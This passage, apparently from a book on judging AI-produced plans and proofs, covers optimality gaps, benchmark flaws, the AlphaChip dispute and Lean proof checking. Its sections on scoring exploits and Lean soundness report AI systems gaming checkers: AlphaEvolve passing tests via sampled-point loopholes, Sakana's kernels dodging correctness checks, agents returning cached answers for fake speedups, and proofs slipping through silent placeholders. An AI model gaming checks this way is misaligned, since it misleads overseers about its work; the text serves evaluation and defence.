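Chang and colleagues built examples with about 12,500 to 210,000 components, matching the numbers of two-way, three-way and larger connections in real circuits. They tested three academic placement programs and one commercial one. On average, the wires in the programs' arrangements were 1.46 to 2.38 times as long as necessary. When the examples were ten times larger, the average ratio for the best program, mPL, rose from 1.46 to 1.71 on those it could finish. Comparing the programs only with one another would have shown that mPL was the best of the four, but not that its wires were 46%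 too long.

These gaps are exact for the constructed circuits, but the gaps on real chips may be larger or smaller. Kahng and Reda (2006), in *Zero-Change Netlist Transformations*, object that PEKO circuits are unrealistic because all their connections are local. In a PEKO circuit, a connection between two components always joins neighbours in the optimal arrangement, while real circuits also have long connections. Chang and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and added that good results on their examples might not carry over to real circuits. Small changes to the construction also affected the results. When Chang and colleagues added connections to fixed points on the chip, two of the programs improved by 10% and 12%, apparently because the fixed points gave information about where components belonged.

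Cong and others later added long connections to the examples. They could still calculate the wire length of their starting arrangement but no longer knew whether it was optimal, so it served only as a reference solution. Another version of PEKO still had a known optimal solution. It was made by modifying a real circuit until a chosen arrangement was optimal, which left more than 60% of the original connections unchanged.

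Kahng and Reda propose a test that works on any real circuit, even if its optimum is unknown. They run a placement program, then change the circuit in a way that keeps the wire length of the program's arrangement the same and cannot shorten the wires in any other arrangement. For example, they add a component to a connection whose bounding rectangle already encloses it. Then they run the program again on the changed circuit.

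Suppose the first run produces an arrangement with a total wire length of 1,000, and the second produces one with a length of 1,080. The first arrangement would still measure 1,000 on the changed circuit, so the second is at least 80 units longer than the optimum. In Kahng and Reda's experiments, the programs often failed to match their own earlier results, and the shortfall grew as the circuit changed more. The method is a form of the metamorphic testing described earlier, and it has the same weakness. A program that returns 1,000 both times passes, even if the optimum is 700. The measured shortfall also applies only to the changed circuit, and Kahng and Reda doubt that it reveals much about the original one.

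### Estimating the optimum from many runs

If a search program makes random choices, an evaluator can run it many times and use the spread of the results to estimate the optimum. If ten runs produce delivery plans costing between 4,020 and 4,035 euros, the optimum may be close to 4,020, but the narrow spread doesn't prove it. If the costs range from 4,020 to 5,500, there may be much more room for improvement.

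Bruce Golden and Frank Alt turned this idea into a statistical method in 1979. When large random samples are drawn from values that have a lower limit, the minimum of each sample tends to follow a curve called a Weibull distribution, which starts at that limit. Golden and Alt treat each run's final plan as the best of a large sample of plans, fit the curve to the costs of these final plans, and use its starting point as an estimate of the optimal cost.

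The fitted curve also has a scale, *b*, which measures how far the results spread above the starting point. Under a Weibull distribution, the chance that a run ends more than *b* above the optimum is 1/*e*, or about 37%. The chance that all of *n* independent runs do so is 1/*eⁿ*, which for ten runs is about 1 in 22,000. The optimum is therefore almost certainly within *b* of the best result. If the best plan costs 4,020 euros and *b* is 60, the optimum should be between 3,960 and 4,020 euros, and the plan's true gap should be at most 1.5%.

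This confidence assumes that the runs are independent and that their results follow the assumed curve. They may not follow it, because a search program does not pick plans at random and the plans' costs may take only a few distinct values. The evaluator also has to estimate *b* from the same few runs, so the real uncertainty is greater than the calculation implies.

Above all, the program must be able to reach plans close to the optimum. The column-generation solver described earlier used two long pieces of material where one was enough. A hundred runs would all give a result of two, so there would be no spread and the estimated optimum would be twice the real one. An AI agent planning delivery routes could make the same kind of mistake if it always assigned each van to a single district.

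Kenneth Carling and Xiangli Meng tested several versions of these estimates on standard problems of choosing sites for facilities, where the optimal solutions were known. About ten runs were often enough, but the resulting limits were reliable only if the runs had already found very good solutions. It is therefore hard to tell whether the limits are reliable without already knowing that the plans are close to optimal.

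Another approach is to estimate the optimum from the statistical properties of the problem. Wilm Donath calculated expected lower limits on wire length for random circuits and concluded that the placement programs of the time were far from optimal. When Kahng and Reda repeated the calculation for modern programs and circuit sizes, they found extremely large gaps between the limits and the programs' results and suspected that the limits were too low to be informative.

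## What a small measured gap does not show

Even when we measure the gap against the exact optimum rather than a loose bound or weak reference, a plan with a gap of 1% may be bad. A planner with an average gap of 1% may also be worse than one with an average gap of 5%.

### Where zero lies

In the three-item example, loading A alone earns 60 euros and the best load earns 75, so the true gap is 15/75, or 20%. If the customer also pays a fixed 1,000 euros for the van to turn up, whatever it carries, the two loads earn 1,060 and 1,075 euros. The gap falls to 15/1,075, or 1.4%, although the agent's mistake still loses 15 euros. Even an empty van would have a gap of only 75/1,075, or 7%.

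Rewording the objective can also change the gap. Suppose a company has goods worth 10,000 euros to load into a van, but they don't all fit. The best load leaves goods worth 100 euros behind, and the agent's load leaves 150. The agent's load is 0.5% worse than the best one if the objective is to maximize the value carried, but 50% worse if it is to minimize the value left behind.

In 1981, Eitan Zemel objected to using percentage error to judge solutions to problems made up of yes-or-no decisions. Replacing each decision with its opposite, so that "load this item" becomes "leave this item", changes the percentage error but not the possible plans or their order from best to worst. Zemel argued that a proper measure of quality should stay the same too.

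One alternative divides the loss by the difference in value between the best and worst feasible plans. Marc Demange and Vangelis Paschos developed a theory of this measure in the 1990s, and Refael Hassin and Samir Khuller studied it in 2001 under the name z-approximation. For the van, the worst load is an empty one, so the gap for A alone is 15/75, or 20%, with or without the fixed fee. The gap is the same if we count the value left behind. Hassin and Khuller also noted that an ordinary ratio guarantee, such as staying within twice the optimum, is worthless if even the worst plan meets it.

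A gap measured as a share of the range between the best and worst plans can look small because the worst plan is absurd. If the cheapest delivery routes cost 4,000 euros and the most wasteful cost 24,000, a plan costing 4,400 has a gap of only 2%. Finding the worst plan can also be as hard as finding the best.

A company will usually learn more by comparing the agent's plan with the plan it would otherwise use. If the agent's plan costs 4,400 euros, the alternative 4,500 and the best possible plan 4,000, the agent has saved 100 of a possible 500 euros, or 20%. Adding a fixed cost to every plan doesn't change this share. If the company knows only that the best plan costs at least 3,900 euros, it still knows that the agent achieved at least 100/600, or 17%, of the possible saving.

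A fixed delay can also make a much faster program look only slightly faster. KernelBench is a benchmark in which AI models write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip (GPU). Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains that dozens of the original tasks ran for only microseconds, so launching a kernel could take longer than the kernel's work. If launching takes 10 microseconds, a kernel that cuts the work from 2 microseconds to 1 reduces the total only from 12 to 11. The lab enlarged the tasks, aiming for running times of 1 to 15 milliseconds.

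### Which results go into the average

Suppose one solver has a mean gap of 1% on the 40 of 100 problems it can solve, and another has a mean gap of 5% on all 100. The second solver could have a mean gap of 0.5% on the same 40 problems and 8% on the other 60. It would then be better on the problems both can solve and the only one to produce plans for the rest. We can't tell from the two overall means whether this is so. An evaluator can compare the solvers on the 40 shared problems and report the failures separately, or count how many of the 100 problems each solver solves to a fixed standard.

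Counting only feasible plans instead of all the examples can reverse a ranking. In *FrontierOR*, the benchmark of 180 planning problems, programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro returned feasible plans for 46% of the large examples, and about 91% of those plans were within 1% of Gurobi's or better. Programs written by Claude Fable 5 returned feasible plans for 69% of the large examples, and about 87% of those plans met the same standard. Across all the large examples, Claude Fable 5 met the standard on 60% and Gemini on 42%.

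This problem is much older than AI-written programs. In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, Howe and Dahlman (2002) called the share of problems solved the basic measure of a planner's performance, but found that research papers tended not to report it directly. Researchers usually tested each new planner on a fairly small selection of problems, which could favour some planners over others.

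Reporting the best of many attempts causes a related error. Suppose a planner's gap is equally likely to be anything from 2% to 10% on each run. The average gap is then 6%, but the best of 20 runs has an average gap of about 2.4%. Someone who can run the planner 20 times may reasonably use the best plan, since each plan's objective value is easy to compute, but someone who will run it only once should expect a gap of 6%.

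Picking the best candidate is riskier when searching for a program rather than a single plan, because the winner may suit only the examples used to pick it. *FrontierOR* measured this on its 50 harder problems. Three AI search systems each tried up to 20 programs per problem and scored them on one large example. The chosen programs were then run on four new examples not used in the search. A program succeeded on an example if it came within 1% of Gurobi's result at least as fast as Gurobi did. With CORAL, the best of the three systems, the success rate rose from 50% to 98% on the scoring examples, but only from 51% to 78% on the new ones. The starting programs did about equally well on both sets, so the new examples were probably not much harder. The search did improve the programs, but the gain on the scoring examples was almost twice the gain on the new ones. On seven of the 50 problems,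 the chosen program did worse on the new examples than the one it replaced.

Reporting every attempt avoids another kind of selection. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly revises programs and a scoring program ranks the results. They published their results on all 67 mathematical problems they tried. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36, and fell short on the rest. A reader who saw only the 23 improvements could not tell whether they came from 25 attempts or 1,000.

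### From small examples to real ones

A program that tries every possible load finds the optimum for 20 items after about a million loads. For 60 items, it would need 36 years on a computer that checks a billion loads per second. The program's 0% gap on small examples therefore doesn't show how good its plan would be after an hour on a large one.

AI-written programs that run on a small example often fail to produce a feasible plan for larger ones. Each *FrontierOR* problem comes with one tiny example and five large ones, and the median problem has roughly 40,000 decisions and 18,000 rules at full size. Claude Fable 5's programs ran without crashing on 99% of the tiny examples but returned feasible plans for only 69% of the large ones. Some of this drop came from programs that ran on the tiny example but already broke a rule there, and some from the larger size.

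AlphaEvolve showed a milder version of the same effect. When Georgiev and colleagues gave it hints from a published paper about sets of points built from prime numbers, it reproduced the paper's construction and slightly improved on it. The improvement came from small tricks that happened to work for small primes.

Real problems can also differ from test problems in structure. Howe and Dahlman describe earlier work on factory scheduling in which good performance on standard test problems did not carry over to problems with a more realistic structure. For a delivery company, past working days make a better test than standard problems, if the evaluator reports the gap separately for quiet and busy days.

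### The wrong problem, solved to optimality

A solver can report a gap of 0% after an invented rule has excluded cheaper plans. *OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which some regions have spare medicine and others have too little. A language model had to write a program to find the cheapest shipments. It ruled out shipments between regions with a surplus, on the grounds that they could only add cost. But sending medicine through another surplus region can be cheaper than sending it directly to a region that needs it. If sending a box directly costs 10 euros and the two legs of the detour cost 3 and 4, the model's plan costs 43% more than necessary.

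A formulation can also omit a rule without changing the optimal value, as with the missing depot rule described earlier. Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, asked a language model to formulate an aircraft assignment problem with four kinds of rule. Its formulation included the rules on aircraft availability and passenger demand, but omitted those on capacity and on each decision being yes or no. The solution still had an optimality gap of zero, but with more passengers the same formulation might overload a plane.

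Newer models make such mistakes too. *FrontierOR* classified the errors in AI-written programs and found that wrong or missing rules were the largest category for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39% of its errors. The largest category for Claude Fable 5 was ordinary programming mistakes, at 32%.

The benchmarks that test this skill also contain many errors. They typically compare the optimal value from a model's program with a stored answer, so they reject a correct program when the stored answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues had university optimisation experts review three widely used benchmarks four times over a month. They found that 50% of the problems in IndustryOR, 51% in Mamo-Complex and 41% in OptMATH needed correction or clarification. Some had wrong answers, and others had missing data or no feasible solution. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) reports a similar error rate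 for IndustryOR, 54%, and rates above 15% for all but one of the other benchmarks it examined.

After the corrections, the accuracy of one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, rose from between 40% and 60% to between 70% and 90%, with no change to the model. Part of the rise may have come from clearer questions rather than corrected answers. Either way, most of the model's apparent weakness came from flaws in the test. Models may still make real errors on the corrected problems. GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, solved about 83% of the corrected IndustryOR problems when it could revise its program over five rounds.

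A company with no stored answer can test an agent's formulation on plans whose status it already knows. A plan that breaks exactly one rule, as in the tests by Luo and colleagues described earlier, shows whether the formulation includes that rule. The company can also test routes that its drivers have completed. If the formulation rejects them, the agent has probably invented a rule, and if it gives them a different cost from the one in the accounts, the objective is wrong.

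### When the search exploits the scoring program

A bug that overstates the quality of one plan in 10,000 does little harm if someone checks a few plans, but it can ruin an AI search that generates 10,000 plans and keeps the one with the highest score.

Georgiev and colleagues saw this happen with AlphaEvolve, which sometimes found loopholes in the scoring program instead of genuine solutions. One source of loopholes was checking a condition at a limited number of points when it must hold everywhere. Suppose a curve must never go below zero, and the scoring program checks it at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A wave that peaks at each of those points and dips below zero between them will pass. Adding more points makes the loophole smaller, but closing it requires a proof that the curve stays at or above zero on every interval between points. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions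 in Combinatorics* (2026), another study using AlphaEvolve, leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

Scoring errors have also led developers to make public claims they later had to withdraw. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer wrote GPU kernels 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The company then found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised and promised a revised paper.

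*EvoEngineer* (2025) later retested the kernels that Sakana AI had released. Their median speedup over ordinary PyTorch was 0.82, so the typical kernel was slower than the code it was meant to replace. Sakana AI's original scripts gave a figure of 1.13, but *EvoEngineer* cautions that the two are not directly comparable because those scripts are not public. When its researchers reran the AI system with the loophole closed, the median speedup was 1.10, so the method worked, but the gain was small.

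*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Sakana AI's own follow-up study of KernelBench, found kernels with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Excluding the tasks with known flaws lowered the study's average speedup from 3.13 to 1.49. A few false results can raise an average this much. If 98 kernels give no speedup and two appear to be 100 times faster, the average speedup is 2.98, but the median is 1.

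The kernels exploited simple flaws. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a kernel that did nothing, while the checker read the correct answer from memory that the reference program had just used. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), an agent reported speedups of more than 1,000 times from a kernel that could calculate the answer once and return the saved copy on every later run. The researchers then added rules against such tricks to every agent's instructions. Instructions alone don't prevent cheating, so it is safer to change the inputs before each timed run and keep the evaluation code where the agent cannot edit it.

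### Results that are too good

A proven bound can expose some of these errors. In the example of the van with three items, no permitted load is worth more than 92 euros. If an agent reports a load worth 100 euros, it has broken a rule, added up the value wrongly or solved a different problem, unless the bound is wrong. Here the agent chose A and B, which together weigh 11 units, but the van can carry only 10.

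For kernels, the hardware limits how short the running time can be. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates this limit for multiplying two tables, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, on Nvidia's H100 chip. The usual method takes about 137 billion operations. The chip can perform at most about 990 trillion per second, so the calculation takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data to and from memory takes at least 0.029 milliseconds and can happen at the same time. If a kernel's measured time is 0.05 milliseconds, then the kernel has almost certainly skipped some of the work or the measurement has left some of it out.

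Methods that multiply large tables with fewer operations than the standard method have existed since 1969, so a kernel slightly faster than 0.138 milliseconds could in principle be genuine. Every method must still read the two tables and write the result.

Staying within the bound does little to show that a result is correct. An agent that falsely reports a load worth 80 euros passes the check against the bound of 92 euros, although the best possible load is worth 75. A kernel that skips half its work may also stay within the hardware limit if the other half runs slowly.

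### What the objective leaves out

The cheapest delivery plan may leave no spare time between stops, so one traffic jam delays every later delivery. Suppose it costs 4,000 euros, and another plan costs 4,080 but leaves 15 minutes of spare time on each route. The second plan has a gap of 2%, but a company that pays penalties for late deliveries may prefer it. The cheapest plan may also give one driver an 11-hour day and another a 5-hour day, or send heavy vans past a school. An evaluator can add limits on spare time, working hours and routes to the rules, or report all three alongside the cost.

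Sometimes the developers know what they want but can't practically measure it for every candidate, so they use a proxy, a quantity that is quicker to calculate and should favor the same candidates. A long dispute about Google's AI system for designing chips shows how much can depend on the choice of proxy and baseline, the rival method used for comparison.

In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system that arranges a chip's macros, its large components such as blocks of memory. They reported that it produced layouts in less than six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers on power use, performance and area. The system learns by trial and error to reduce a proxy cost, which combines estimated wire length with penalties for crowded wires and components. The real power use and speed become clear only after other software has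 placed the remaining components and routed the wires, which takes far longer.

Critics objected to both the comparison and the proxy. One of them was Andrew Kahng, who with Reda devised the test for real circuits described earlier. In early 2023 he and his colleagues reported that simulated annealing usually reached a lower proxy cost than the code Google had released. Simulated annealing is a search method from the 1980s that makes random changes and occasionally accepts a worse layout. They also found that proxy cost was only weakly related to the quality of the finished design, so a system that achieved a lower proxy cost could still produce a worse chip.

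Google researchers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the critics had not tested the method as published. They said the critics had not trained the system on other chips beforehand, had given it much less computing power, and had stopped training too early. They also objected that the test chips used outdated technology, and pointed out that Google had used the system, now called AlphaChip, to design several generations of its own AI chips. *Nature* re-examined the paper and published an addendum in September 2024, but did not retract it.

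The critics have since revised their study to address some of these points. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) test the AlphaChip release with and without earlier training, and include designs in more modern chip technology. They also strengthen their version of simulated annealing by running several searches at once and replacing the failing ones with copies of the best. They measure power, performance and area after routing with a commercial design tool, so the result no longer depends on the proxy. They say Google's claims about large chips and the benefits of earlier training are still unconfirmed.

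Google's use of AlphaChip on commercial chips is good evidence that its layouts are usable, but outsiders can't see what another method would have achieved on the same designs. The public tests allow that comparison, but only for the designs and training that outsiders can reproduce. It is therefore still unsettled whether AlphaChip beats the best conventional methods given the same time and computing power.

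### What a gap report has to state

A useful report on a single plan gives the amounts behind the percentage gap, because a company can't tell from the percentage alone how much of the cost was fixed or how much the agent saved. Suppose the agent's delivery plan costs 4,120 euros, including 1,000 for van hire, which every plan includes. A solver has proved that no plan costs less than 4,000 euros, and the company's dispatcher had planned the same day for 4,300. The proven gap is 120/4,000, or 3%. Without the van hire it is 120/3,000, or 4%. The agent's plan costs 180 euros less than the dispatcher's, and the most any plan could have saved is 300, so the agent achieved at least 60% of the possible saving.

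If the figure describes a planner's general performance, the report also has to include how many days the planner attempted, how large the planning problems were, and how many days ended without a feasible plan. It should state how many runs were made for each plan, how the reported plan was chosen, and whether the test days were used at all in developing the planner.

The company also needs the full list of rules and costs given to the solver, in words the dispatcher can check. A program the agent could not alter should have confirmed that the plan was feasible and recalculated its cost. Finally, the report should give results that the objective does not include, such as the longest driver shift and the number of late deliveries when traffic is slow.

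## Proofs checked by computer

A proof assistant such as Lean requires the writer to supply every step of a proof in a form a program can check. This used to take a great deal of work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI system had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, far more than anyone is likely to read.

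### From a proof to a term

Programmers give each expression a type, which records what kind of thing it is. For example, the type of 7 is "whole number". In Lean, a statement such as "7 is prime" is also a type, and any expression of that type is a proof that 7 is prime. To check a proof, Lean works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement.

Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

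```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line states that, for any two statements *p* and *q*, if *h* is a proof of "*p* and *q*", then "*q* and *p*" follows. The second line is the proof, an expression that logicians call a term.

The kernel, the small core of Lean that checks proofs, starts with the innermost parts of the term. Since *h* proves "*p* and *q*", `h.right` proves *q* and `h.left` proves *p*. The rule `And.intro` takes proofs of two statements and returns a proof that both hold, in the order given. Here it returns a proof of "*q* and *p*", which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts it. If the term used `h.left h.right` instead, it would prove "*p* and *q*" and the kernel would reject it.

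Some steps need calculation. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, the kernel evaluates both sides and confirms that they match. Longer proofs also cite earlier theorems, many of them from Mathlib, a shared library that, according to Hales, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

People and AI models usually write tactics rather than long terms. Tactics are commands, such as "split the goal into two parts" or "simplify", that Lean runs to build the term. A bug in a tactic doesn't make the result unsafe, because the kernel checks the finished term. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a professor, an amateur or an AI model wrote the proof. The term is a certificate for the theorem, much like the multipliers that prove a bound on a delivery plan.

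### What the reader still has to trust

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs, and the logic it applies could in principle contain a contradiction. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates ordinary set theory into a logic of this kind, and translates a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore lead to a contradiction in the extended set theory.

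The kernel accepts any axiom that the author declares, even a false one. It also takes the definitions as given. If an imported library defines "prime" as "odd", the kernel will accept a proof that 9 is prime.

Compiling Lean files is another risk because they can contain programs that run during compilation. A harmful program could interfere with Lean's records or with the computer. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. A model trained to get its proofs accepted may learn to exploit the system even without bad intentions.

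### The checks, from weakest to strongest

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tells readers of AI-generated Lean code to ask first whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and then whether the code compiles. Compiling can require a powerful machine. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

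When a Lean theorem compiles in the usual editor, two blue ticks appear beside it, though its proof may still be incomplete. People can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and fill it in later. Lean warns about a `sorry` in the theorem itself, but a theorem that relies on an unfinished lemma still gets the ticks.

An AI model has already benefited from this kind of gap. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), Niels Voss recalls that some proofs in the DeepSeek-Prover V2 paper were invalid. In the version of Lean that the researchers used, a command that searched for a useful theorem could fail and insert a `sorry` without warning.

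The Lean command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by the theorems it relies on. If any of those proofs contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, the list includes `sorryAx`. A sound proof normally uses no axioms beyond three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection without saying how. The third lets a proof treat related objects as one, just as 1:00 and 13:00 are the same hour on a 12-hour clock.

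Any other axiom needs an explanation. Rute can imagine a legitimate proof that assumes an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but thinks each such axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". Lean can run a long calculation as ordinary compiled code and accept the answer through the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`. The proof then depends on the compiler and on library functions that the kernel never checks. The company Harmonic used this shortcut in its proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Kim Morrison reviewed the uses by hand and found them acceptable.

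Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why Lean marking a proof as correct is not enough. The security company got Lean to accept a very short false proof by exploiting a bug in a function that cuts up text. The bug was not in the kernel, and the trick is visible in the list of axioms.

The list of axioms can also mislead. In 2023 Jannis Limperg wrote a program that ran inside Lean and produced a proof of a contradiction without any sign of it in the list. The tool lean4checker guards against such tricks by reading the compiled files and replaying every stored proof through the kernel. However, it doesn't verify the format of those files, and it can't help if a harmful program took over the computer during the build.

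Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, deals with both problems. Someone the reader trusts writes the theorem's statement in a separate "challenge" file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where harmful code can do little damage, and exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the proved theorem matches the one in the challenge file, then replays the proof through the kernel. A submission that quietly redefines "prime" fails the comparison, but the wrong theorem can still pass if the challenge file misstates the intended one.

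In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard wrote in mid-November that nobody had yet run all of these tests on many of them, though he had no reason to expect failures.

The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel, so the last check is to run the exported proof through other people's kernels, such as nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Comparator's "paranoid" mode now runs two versions of Lean's own kernel and four others.

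### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it, but it was invalid. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an account of the incident by Leo de Moura, who created Lean. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold. Every statement follows from a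 contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of `False` can be made to accept both the Collatz conjecture and its negation.

Two unrelated bugs had let the disproof through. When Lean's kernel translated a certain kind of definition into a simpler form, one part could disappear without being checked. Nanoda did check that part, but it failed to verify a name in a different kind of expression. The disproof used an expression of that kind, which the old nanoda wrongly accepted, in the part that Lean's kernel didn't check.

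Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the kernel bug, because an earlier stage of Lean would have caught the faulty expression. The disproof bypassed that stage by using a program to send its definition straight to the kernel. Comparator gave no protection by itself, since it relied on the same kernel. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), nanoda did not share the kernel's bug. Nanoda had a different bug, but it had been fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

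Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report and released a corrected version the same day. Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda. A second checker protects well against accidental errors, which are unlikely to fool two separate programs, but less well against someone who deliberately builds one proof around known bugs in both, especially if users are slow to update.

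A week before the Collatz bug, Patrick Hulin found another with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, as Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) records. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists fixes for five bugs that could let a false proof through, including these two, and for a possible sixth. Two of the five could make Comparator accept a false proof when it used only Lean's kernel.

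*Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) attributes the sudden run of bugs to AI models, which had become very good at finding them. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being told to. The two people who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* have bet on whether this will happen. One of them expects it to, because developers increasingly train AI models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and such training often produces models that cheat. The invalid DeepSeek proofs are a partial precedent, because no one asked that model to exploit a bug, but it may only have repeated a command that had worked before.

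### The argument over large kernels

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) argues that the Collatz incident reflects a flaw in Lean's design. Paulson helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, which follows a different design, dating from the 1970s. As *50 years of proof assistants* explains, that design makes "theorem" a protected data type, and only the kernel's inference rules can produce objects of that type. Any object of that type must therefore have a valid proof, and the system doesn't have to keep the proof afterwards.

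Lean keeps its proofs as terms. Paulson objects that these take up a lot of memory, and that systems of this kind seem to need much more machinery in the kernel. The Collatz bug was in the part of that machinery that handles complicated definitions. Isabelle handles such definitions outside the kernel, using simpler rules, so a mistake there is less likely to produce a false theorem. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had bugs of this kind too.

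Supporters of stored proofs say that other programs can check them independently. Paulson replies that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He regards stored proofs as a burdensome backup that fails when it is needed.

De Moura draws the opposite conclusion from the same incident. The disproof needed two different bugs in two programs, so checking with a second kernel still works if both are up to date. Independent checkers' lack of past successes is also weak evidence against them. Breitner says that for many years people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel, so a second checker had little to catch.

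Stored proofs also let the recipient of an AI system's proof check the exported data without running any of the AI's code, whereas Isabelle normally has to rerun the proof script. But Paulson's point about size still holds, since a kernel with fewer rules has fewer places for a bug. Lean's developers have since simplified its logic to make checkers easier to write, and they run a public comparison of 36 checkers. Breitner also wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That proof assumes only standard set theory, and it addresses Paulson's concern more directly than another unverified checker would.

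### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

Breitner's checker soon had a serious test when, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the new Hadamard matrices, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2.

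*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge posted a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files instead of a conventional paper. The files contain about 17 million lines of code and no comments. Reading them at one line per second, without a break, would take more than six months. Alpöge also had a prose draft, which had passed 250,000 pages, but decided not to publish it. The files also prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which makes the same kind of claim about functions that track primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

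Readers could check the statement without reading the proof, because Mathlib already contained a short formal version of the hypothesis. Number theorists and Lean experts had vetted that version long before Alpöge's release, so he could not have worded it to suit his proof. In a discussion Rute had opened eleven months earlier, Elliot Glazer imagined a website with a single text box that would show a congratulatory message to anyone who pasted in a valid Lean proof of this statement.

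The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the day after the release, with the endorsement of the organisation that develops Lean. It expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct and goes through Buzzard's questions. Dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several kernels had accepted the exported proof, which contained no executable code.

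The joint statement was premature in listing Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. According to Maier, the kernel had replayed all the compiled files, but on the morning of 22 November it had not finished checking the full export. The kernel stages of the official Comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, were also unfinished.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives no result for those runs, but a shorter proof soon made them less important. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Its theorems are worded the same as the original's. The next day, the short version passed Comparator's paranoid mode after five hours.

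| Check | Original proof | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Files compile | All 175,187 | All 794 |
| Axioms used | The three standard ones | The three standard ones |
| Replay through Lean's kernel | Accepted every file | Accepted every file |
| Comparison with the separate statement | Passed in two tools | Passed in Comparator |
| Lean's own kernels on the exported proof | Unfinished on 22 November | Both accepted |
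| nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron | All accepted | All accepted |

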